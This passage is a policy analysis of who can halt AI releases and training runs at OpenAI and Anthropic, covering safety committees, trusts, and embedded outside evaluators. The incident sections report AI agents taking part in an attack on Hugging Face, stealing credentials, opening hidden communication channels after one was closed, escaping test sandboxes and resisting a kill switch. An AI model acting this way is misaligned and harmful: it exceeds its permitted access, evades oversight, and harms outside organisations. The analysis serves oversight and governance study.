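The best evidence supports having someone other than the people being overseen choose and pay the overseer, and then checking the overseer's work. Random assignment, however, requires a pool of qualified people. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but a space agency may have only a handful of engineers who understand a particular booster joint, and most of them may have worked on it. An independent body could at least choose among them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning overseers for more than a year at a time when the job takes long to learn.

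Publishing the reasons for overriding a halt takes little effort and is probably worthwhile even without a trial of its effects. A manager who knows outsiders will read his reasons has to find ones he can defend. But the rules must specify what to publish. NRC OIG found that the agency's public inspection reports varied in how much they disclosed about the evidence behind them, because the standard for listing documents was unclear.

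Banning officers from later working for the firm would remove one of the hidden rewards in Laffont and Tirole's model, but it would also discourage engineers from taking the post, which weakens the case for a ban. The NRC already has trouble filling its own posts. The bank study doesn't settle whether a ban is justified, because the jobs open to a state bank examiner may be worth much less than those open to someone who can delay a billion-dollar product.

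### From routine inspections to rare disasters

All of these studies depended on large numbers of similar decisions. Suppose one safety officer approves launches with a 1% chance of disaster and a stricter one approves only those with a 0.5% chance. After 100 launches each, the first would have a 37% chance of having had no disasters, and the second a 61% chance. An accident record of that length could not reliably show which officer was stricter, let alone whether a new safeguard had changed either officer's decisions.

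Surprise checks also deter people less when decisions are rare. If the checks in Gujarat fell independently on one visit in five, an auditor who invented his readings on ten visits had about an 89% chance that a check would cover at least one. An officer who gives in to the firm only once in his career, on the decision that matters most to it, would face a 20% chance of being checked. The firm would also have much more to gain from his silence than a textile plant has from one false reading.

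The bank study comes closest to addressing rare disasters, because it linked lenient ratings to severe distress years later. But it covered thousands of banks over a period that included a financial crisis. No organisation launches crewed spacecraft in such numbers, and most would want to identify a lenient officer before the first accident.

The methods carry over better than the numbers. An organisation can repeat the work behind an officer's decision to allow a launch, even though it can't repeat the launch to see whether he was right. A second team could rerun a simulator test or classify the same anomaly without knowing the first team's answer. An independent repeat of Boeing's simulator test would have had a good chance of exposing the four-second assumption. The organisation can also measure how often the two teams disagree without waiting for an accident to show which was right.

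Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A safety organisation could similarly slip a known fault into a set of test records. It could then test the officer much more often than real hazards do, and would soon detect one who had stopped reading the files. The method would be less useful against an officer who reports every ordinary fault but gives way when a halt would cost the firm $50 million.

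## Who can stop a release or a training run inside an AI company

Among the leading AI companies, the body that most resembles an independent safety officer is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when the company's own rules would allow it. But in the summer of 2026, the decisions about stopping that went worst at OpenAI concerned tests of unreleased models, and company staff made them. By September, OpenAI had not said whether the committee knew about those decisions at the time.

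### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Before OpenAI releases a model, staff test it against the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company then evaluates the risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, is made up of board members. It oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has dealt with its concerns.

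In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities. She reviewed the plan for a year and attached conditions before agreeing not to oppose it. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists several that concern the committee:

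- It remains a committee of the nonprofit's board and does not move to the company's board.
- It may review safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It may require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

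The committee can halt a release even if the thresholds permit it. If OpenAI's staff rate a model too leniently, the committee can block its release without first winning an argument about the rating. This avoids a weakness of the shuttle programme, where the lost foam was put in a low category, so nobody had to consider stopping.

Another condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. In the stopping rule p × L × e > C, the cost of a halt (C) therefore no longer includes OpenAI's lost revenue. It could still include the benefits the public would miss during a delay, and a manager who wanted to release a model could make that figure large too. A ban on weighing costs also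 needs someone to enforce it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar ban, but according to its inspector general, its staff let Davis-Besse keep running out of concern for the owner's costs.

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before a final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

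His testimony is stronger evidence than the written power alone, since the crew of *Deepwater Horizon* also had a written power to stop work and did not use it on the night of the blowout. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A three-month delay against Altman's wishes would show real authority, while a three-day delay for a missing test result would be routine. The lack of pushback might mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has made only requests the company could easily grant.

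### Part-time directors on overlapping boards

All of the committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. Inside Philanthropy reported that by midyear the nonprofit had a chief financial officer and a director of operations but no executive director.

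The restructuring terms require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, so OpenAI may have lent staff to the committee without announcing it. But borrowed staff would depend on the company's managers for their next job. If the committee has no staff, its directors have to judge a model largely on the company's own figures.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so his answer does not deny the committee's role. It suggests that OpenAI's leaders see safety as the company's job, with the nonprofit's committee reviewing what the company brings to it.

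Nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that this is meant to advance the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". That is a sensible aim for a business, but it works against an independent halt. A director who votes at the nonprofit to hold back a model is also responsible, as a director of the company, for how the decision affects its business. The restructuring terms require directors with both roles to attend yearly training on their different duties, which may help them notice the conflict but does not remove it.

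Two newer directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI profiles both companies as customers on its website. No evidence has emerged that these ties affected a decision about safety.

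Shareholders have a little leverage over these dual directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors of the company, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. The nonprofit owned about 26% of the company at the time. If votes follow shares, the other owners would need about nine in ten of their votes to remove a director without the nonprofit's support. They cannot remove Kolter this way because he has no seat on the company's board. But the Delaware conditions list no protection against his removal as chair, and most of the nonprofit directors who would presumably decide the matter also sit on the company's board.

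The nonprofit also gains when OpenAI grows. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The nonprofit also has a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions on releases. A halt that took $1 billion off the company's value would reduce the value of the nonprofit's stake by $260 million. The directors wouldn't lose their own money, but the nonprofit funds causes such as curing diseases, and a conscientious director may find that a more persuasive reason to release a model than personal profit.

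### Paul Christiano's appointment and OpenAI's replies

The agreement gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Any other member of the committee must therefore sit on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, described the appointment as the bare minimum, made about six weeks before the deadline during an uproar over safety.

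Christiano is more qualified than the appointment required. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, founded a research centre on the same problem, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He can probably follow a technical argument that a banker would have to take on trust. He also knows and has worked with some of the people he will oversee, which is the drawback of such knowledge in Vaughan's dilemma. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

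In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not tie them to any one release. Halting a single model would remove only part of the risk, because other developers would continue, so the estimates do not determine when he should vote for a halt.

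They do give outsiders something to compare his later decisions with. If Christiano's view of the danger softens over the next few years while the evidence stays the same, people will be able to see the change.

OpenAI has said little about the other criticisms. TechCrunch got no answer when it asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the summer's incidents, and Kolter had not commented publicly on them, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's.

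The agreement also requires OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include every halt or delay the committee had required, the number of staff supporting the committee, and how and when the company told the committee about incidents. These details would reveal more about how the committee works than any description of its powers.

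### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a safety officer inside the company and a trust outside it. It created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy's October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the company to go ahead. That month, the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of its seven co-founders.

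Kaplan knew the models well, and a co-founder is hard to dismiss. But he was a senior executive and part-owner of a company that makes money by releasing models, so he does not fit the definition of an independent safety officer. His co-signature made it harder for the chief executive to proceed alone but did not involve anyone from outside line management.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause prevents less harm if a rival builds the same thing a month later. But an officer who wants a halt now has to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead, as well as that a safeguard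 is missing, and the people best placed to judge the company's lead are the ones running its development.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its public share offering, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. The co-founders will hold a different share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including electing the remaining directors.

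The trust's majority may be less secure than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects three of seven directors and shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

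None of this gives the trust a direct way to stop a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that, under the powers in the filing, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and can act only through the directors it chooses. To stop a model, the trustees would have to persuade or replace those directors, and the board would then have to order it. That might work for a long dispute about the company's direction, but it would be far too slow if a test went wrong over a weekend.

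The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee could act faster than the trust, but its two members have other careers, so they would depend heavily on what the company's staff told them.

Even a clear power over the board can fail when someone uses it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if employees sided with the founders.

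| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body outside management | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Power over a release | Can halt it directly | Acts only through the directors it elects |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit; a large majority of shareholders can remove some | The trust elects most, subject to the founders' influence over one seat; shareholders elect the rest |
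| What directors must weigh on safety | The mission alone | Shareholders' interests, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Main weakness | Most nonprofit directors also sit on the company's board | A halt would need several steps |

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is better suited to stopping a single release, because its committee can block one without replacing anybody and its directors are not allowed to weigh profits against safety. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business than most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors, but they are less involved in decisions about any particular model.

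### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers keep these decisions closer to management. In the safety frameworks they published in 2025, Google DeepMind referred serious cases to internal councils, Meta left the decision to senior leaders after a review, and xAI planned to name "risk owners" for particular dangers. All these people worked for the company whose model they were judging. An employee on one of Google's councils may object to a release, but their superiors can overrule them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controlling shareholder, so nobody inside the company can override or dismiss him.

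*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve companies and found that few had written down even a management version of the office. It scored each company's framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process. Total scores ran from 8% to 35%. The median score on the criterion for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored nothing on it.

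The researchers scored documents, so a company could have had a capable risk officer whom its framework did not mention. A good score would not prove independence either, since an executive risk officer may report to the same chief executive as the head of sales. A written role still matters for a halt, because an officer whose power is not written down has to establish it during the argument over whether to stop, when managers have the strongest reason to deny it.

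### The test that OpenAI's staff let continue

The signs of trouble at OpenAI began two months before anyone outside the company was hurt. In May 2026 a team noticed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were exchanging messages although the company had meant to keep them apart. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, staff did not understand the significance. The later decisions went as follows:

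| Date in 2026 | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | On-call staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server | The company repaired the server |
| July 7 | The repair was in place | The company resumed the tests |
| July 11–13 | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | None, because OpenAI did not know |
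| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | The company investigated, with the committee overseeing |

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. About a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to the police, OpenAI realised that its models were behind it.

The June decision was a classification, though perhaps nobody thought of it as one. The phrase "not required" suggests that staff were asking whether a rule obliged them to stop, which is different from asking whether the test was safe to continue. A pause would probably have cost little. If stopping the test for a few days would have cost $1 million, and an escape could do $500 million of damage, half of it preventable by pausing, staff should have stopped at any risk of escape above 0.4%.

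Those figures are invented, and hindsight makes the June signal look clearer than it was. Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable, but judging that fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts staff received that spring and how many were harmless. One OpenAI employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That could mean the alerts were too common to justify a halt each time, or equally that staff had got used to behaviour that should have alarmed them, as Vaughan found had happened with the shuttle's damaged seals.

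The restart on July 7 is harder to defend. The tests had already been disrupted, so the people running them only had to keep them stopped until they understood what had happened. The agents found another way to communicate three days after OpenAI had removed the first. The coalition's account mentions nobody outside the company's staff who had to agree to the restart. Even the American offshore rules require the person in charge to determine that there is no danger before lifting a stop.

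The Safety and Security Committee might have lacked the power to stop these tests even if it had known about them. Its agreed powers cover safety practices in developing models, and it can require safeguards, but the strongest measure the Delaware conditions name is halting a release. A broad reading would count stopping a test or a training run as a safeguard, but the committee would need to know whether that reading holds before it had to stop a test urgently. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain believes that a private document from September 2024 sets out the details.

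This gap is more serious for AI than for drugs or aircraft. An unreleased drug normally harms nobody outside a trial, and a new aircraft is harmless in its hangar. OpenAI's unreleased models attacked another company during a test, so a power to halt that begins at release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

### A model in the top category

At least once, OpenAI's own managers accepted a stricter classification that was bound to slow them down. In August the company reported a preliminary finding that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached "critical" capability in hacking, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused some training and testing, and later confirmed the rating.

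However, the framework did not yet include safeguards for the critical level. It called for stopping further development at that level, and OpenAI had planned to write the safeguards before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 with new protections that the framework did not yet describe.

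NASA's waiver for the shuttle's booster joint partly resembles OpenAI's case, though OpenAI added safeguards before it resumed. In both cases, people with a schedule to meet decided what the higher category would require after the hardware or the model was in it. An independent officer could have insisted on seeing the written standard first.

The company released Astra to customers in early September. If the Safety and Security Committee has the final say on such releases, as TechCrunch reported, it either approved this one or let it pass. Its reasons would be worth reading, because Astra tested how the committee acts when a release gets the highest rating under the company's own framework.

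In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. It covers much of the same ground as the company's Preparedness Framework, but the coalition Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version, partly because it applies mostly to models that outsiders can use and omits the commitment to stop development at the critical level. If the coalition is right, the commitments that might have restrained the July tests are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is freer to change.

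### Two and a half hours in September

In September 2026, OpenAI staff acknowledged an alert, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone manually stopped the activity, amid confusion over whether they should. Much of that delay seems to have come before anyone gave an order, whereas when Starship broke up over the Gulf, the long delay came after the order to destroy it.

When software acts fast, even a short delay can greatly reduce how much harm a stop prevents. The agents in the July attack carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. At that average rate, they would carry out roughly 600 to 900 more in two and a half hours. The September activity may have been much slower or less harmful, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

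The people on duty needed a default more than they needed additional authority. A company could require whoever acknowledges a serious alert to stop the activity within, say, ten minutes unless a named person outside the project approves continuing. Rocket ranges have a similar default for missing tracking data. At an AI company, this rule would cause false stops, some of them overnight. But developers routinely save a training run's progress, so after an unnecessary stop, computers usually sit idle for a while, some work has to be repeated, and the company can resume the next day.

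David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and criticised the company's safety culture in an essay for The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his argument that OpenAI fixes problems only when they emerge. He cites the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, and wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. This is one departing employee's account, and it seems at odds with Kolter's testimony that nobody resisted the committee. Both could be right, because Kolter was describing reviews of finished models and Robinson was describing how the company worked the rest of the time.

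On November 9 OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". A week later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. A better stop control should shorten the time between an order to halt and the halt itself, but it will help less if the person operating it is still unsure whether he may use it.

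### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had planned to release to the public in October, the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed the finding that the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do.

The halt was costly and came before release, in response to the kind of behaviour that had caused the July attack. No public record shows that the Safety and Security Committee, or anyone else outside line management, made the decision. OpenAI's managers may well have made it. That would not be surprising, since NASA's managers also decided, without an order from a safety officer, not to bring the Starliner crew home on a capsule whose safety was in doubt.

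OpenAI's managers had unusually strong reasons for caution in September 2026. Their models had broken into another company's systems in July, and California's attorney general was investigating. A second public failure would have hurt OpenAI as well as outsiders, and might have hurt the company more than a late release, so caution served both its commercial interest and the public's. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do after a year without such incidents, with a rival about to release a similar model.

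The committee may also have influenced the outcome without the public knowing. Kolter testified that the committee's requests for information had often delayed models without a formal halt. If a few questions from him or Christiano led managers to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra, the announcement would have looked the same as if the managers had acted alone.

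## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, who can report but not stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to the summer's incidents by promising to let outsiders examine their work from inside. In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' real systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes. Earlier outside testers mostly tried out a model shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator still works for an outside organisation, but has nearly the same access as an employee to an AI company's staff, systems and records. This lets the evaluator observe a model during training and question the people who make decisions about it.

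Embedded evaluators examine and publish what they find, but the company still decides how to act. When Anthropic announced its first evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". An embedded evaluator is closer to an auditor or adviser than to an independent safety officer. The arrangement is meant to avoid Vaughan's dilemma by giving an outsider an insider's knowledge, and the contract determines how much independence and knowledge the evaluator has.

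### The pledge and the Evaluator Forum's conditions

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and committed his company to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman said on September 12 that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Altman promised "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters reported that OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

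On September 18 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The same day, a group of researchers published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for at least the following:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on what they find.
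- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they may say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak promptly and without a filter to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
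- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and they can count on funding even if they reach such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' or other outsiders' data need protection.

More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The head of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, three organisations that evaluate AI models, also signed in a personal capacity. They stood to benefit from good terms for evaluators, but they also knew which terms mattered in practice. None of the five conditions gives evaluators the power to stop anything.

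### Anthropic's terms with METR, SecureBio and Accenture

Anthropic announced its first detailed terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators could instead see that information and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

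The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) received the widest access. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

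Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

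Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. A trial period is reasonable before a company shows an outsider sensitive material. But Anthropic will make that decision just after reading what SecureBio wrote about it, which gives SecureBio a reason to be tactful, even if nobody at Anthropic wants that.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. The main terms at both companies are as follows:

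| Company and evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions that it may dispute publicly |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Still under discussion in October | Anthropic may comment on and approve reports by new evaluators |
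| OpenAI and METR | Saved versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six researchers for four months, with agreed models, data and staff | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings go to the company and the public |
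| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models during training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He calls the four organisations good choices and welcomes the work, which nobody forced OpenAI to commission. But none of them has an employee's access. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He thinks this looks like a retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to the promised access.

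The details mostly support him. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's review will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also reports that in many cases the company approves each member of an assessor's team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. She added that none could read Slack, the staff's messaging service, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor without Slack would probably miss an exchange like the one in June, when on-call staff decided they did not have to stop a test.

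OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The programme is nonetheless well aimed. Its first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the Safety and Security Committee's powers are least clear. METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines, so OpenAI cannot steer it towards the least troubling transcripts. OpenAI chose the run, but it chose its largest of the kind. If this is the run that OpenAI restarted on August 28, it had been going for more than eleven weeks when the company announced the assessment.

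### What happens after a worrying finding

No evaluator appears to have the power to change a model's risk category, delay a release or pause a training run. If Apollo finds that a model has tried to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's staff decide whether to move the model into a higher risk category. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), companies may test and fix a model several times, but the developer then decides whether to release it.

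In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. The company shared unpublished material with METR, which concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not "adequately" support this claim. METR was judging the argument and did not claim that the risk was high. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along lines the two had already discussed. The review seems to have influenced what Anthropic wrote about the model, but it gave METR no say over whether people could keep using the model in the meantime.

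Under the stopping rule, a late finding also prevents less harm. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted a weekend. A published report may lead OpenAI to change how it runs later tests, but it can't stop a test that is already going wrong.

A finding could have more effect if evaluators sent it straight to someone who can halt a release. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has that power, but its part-time directors appear to have no investigators of their own. Evaluators who report to them directly could supply the knowledge they lack. If findings reach the committee only through OpenAI's managers, the committee depends on those managers to describe problems that might delay their own product.

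### The dispute over publication

Because evaluators cannot stop anything, publication is their main source of influence. Reuters, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, reported that as of October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

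Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

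The terms Anthropic announced within days of the Reuters report fit both accounts, since they gave METR, but not SecureBio, the freedom to publish. Reuters also heard that Anthropic had become more open during the talks. If the first report was accurate, the companies began by asking for more control than Amodei's and Altman's public statements implied, and at least one gave way under pressure from evaluators who could have refused to take part.

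Redaction is hard to police because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training is valuable to competitors, but it may also explain why the model cheats. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly deals with this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects those conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but would have to take Apollo's word for what it showed.

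Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the statements most likely to embarrass it. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, accepted tighter terms, under which the company received a full report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

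### Signs of capture

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry might capture American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a route of influence, nine named information management, and seven named the industry's high status. These are opinions about influence on government, from before embedded evaluation existed, so they can't show that anyone has captured an evaluator. But the first two routes could also work on evaluators. A company sets an evaluator's agenda when it chooses the model and the claims to test, and it manages information when it decides which staff the evaluator may meet.

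The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can influence evaluators without threatening or paying them. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood for two days. They ended up spending six days there over three trips, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps. To read all of the attack's 17,000 or so actions in six days, each researcher would have had to read more than 900 a day, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

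METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the confidential details OpenAI had redacted, nothing important to their conclusions was lost, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that, as they drafted, edited and redacted the report, they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident.

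This is the best evidence so far that dependence on a company affects what evaluators write. It doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because nobody has shown that OpenAI set out to produce this restraint or that the softer wording misled the public. The evaluators' motive was also decent, since an evaluator that no company will let in learns nothing. But the same reasoning will apply to every later report, most strongly when the findings are worst. METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing their restraint, because a captured evaluator would have been more likely to keep quiet.

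### Who pays, and what else they sell

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing fees removes one hold a company might have on METR, but METR still depends on the company for access, which it cannot get from another customer or donor.

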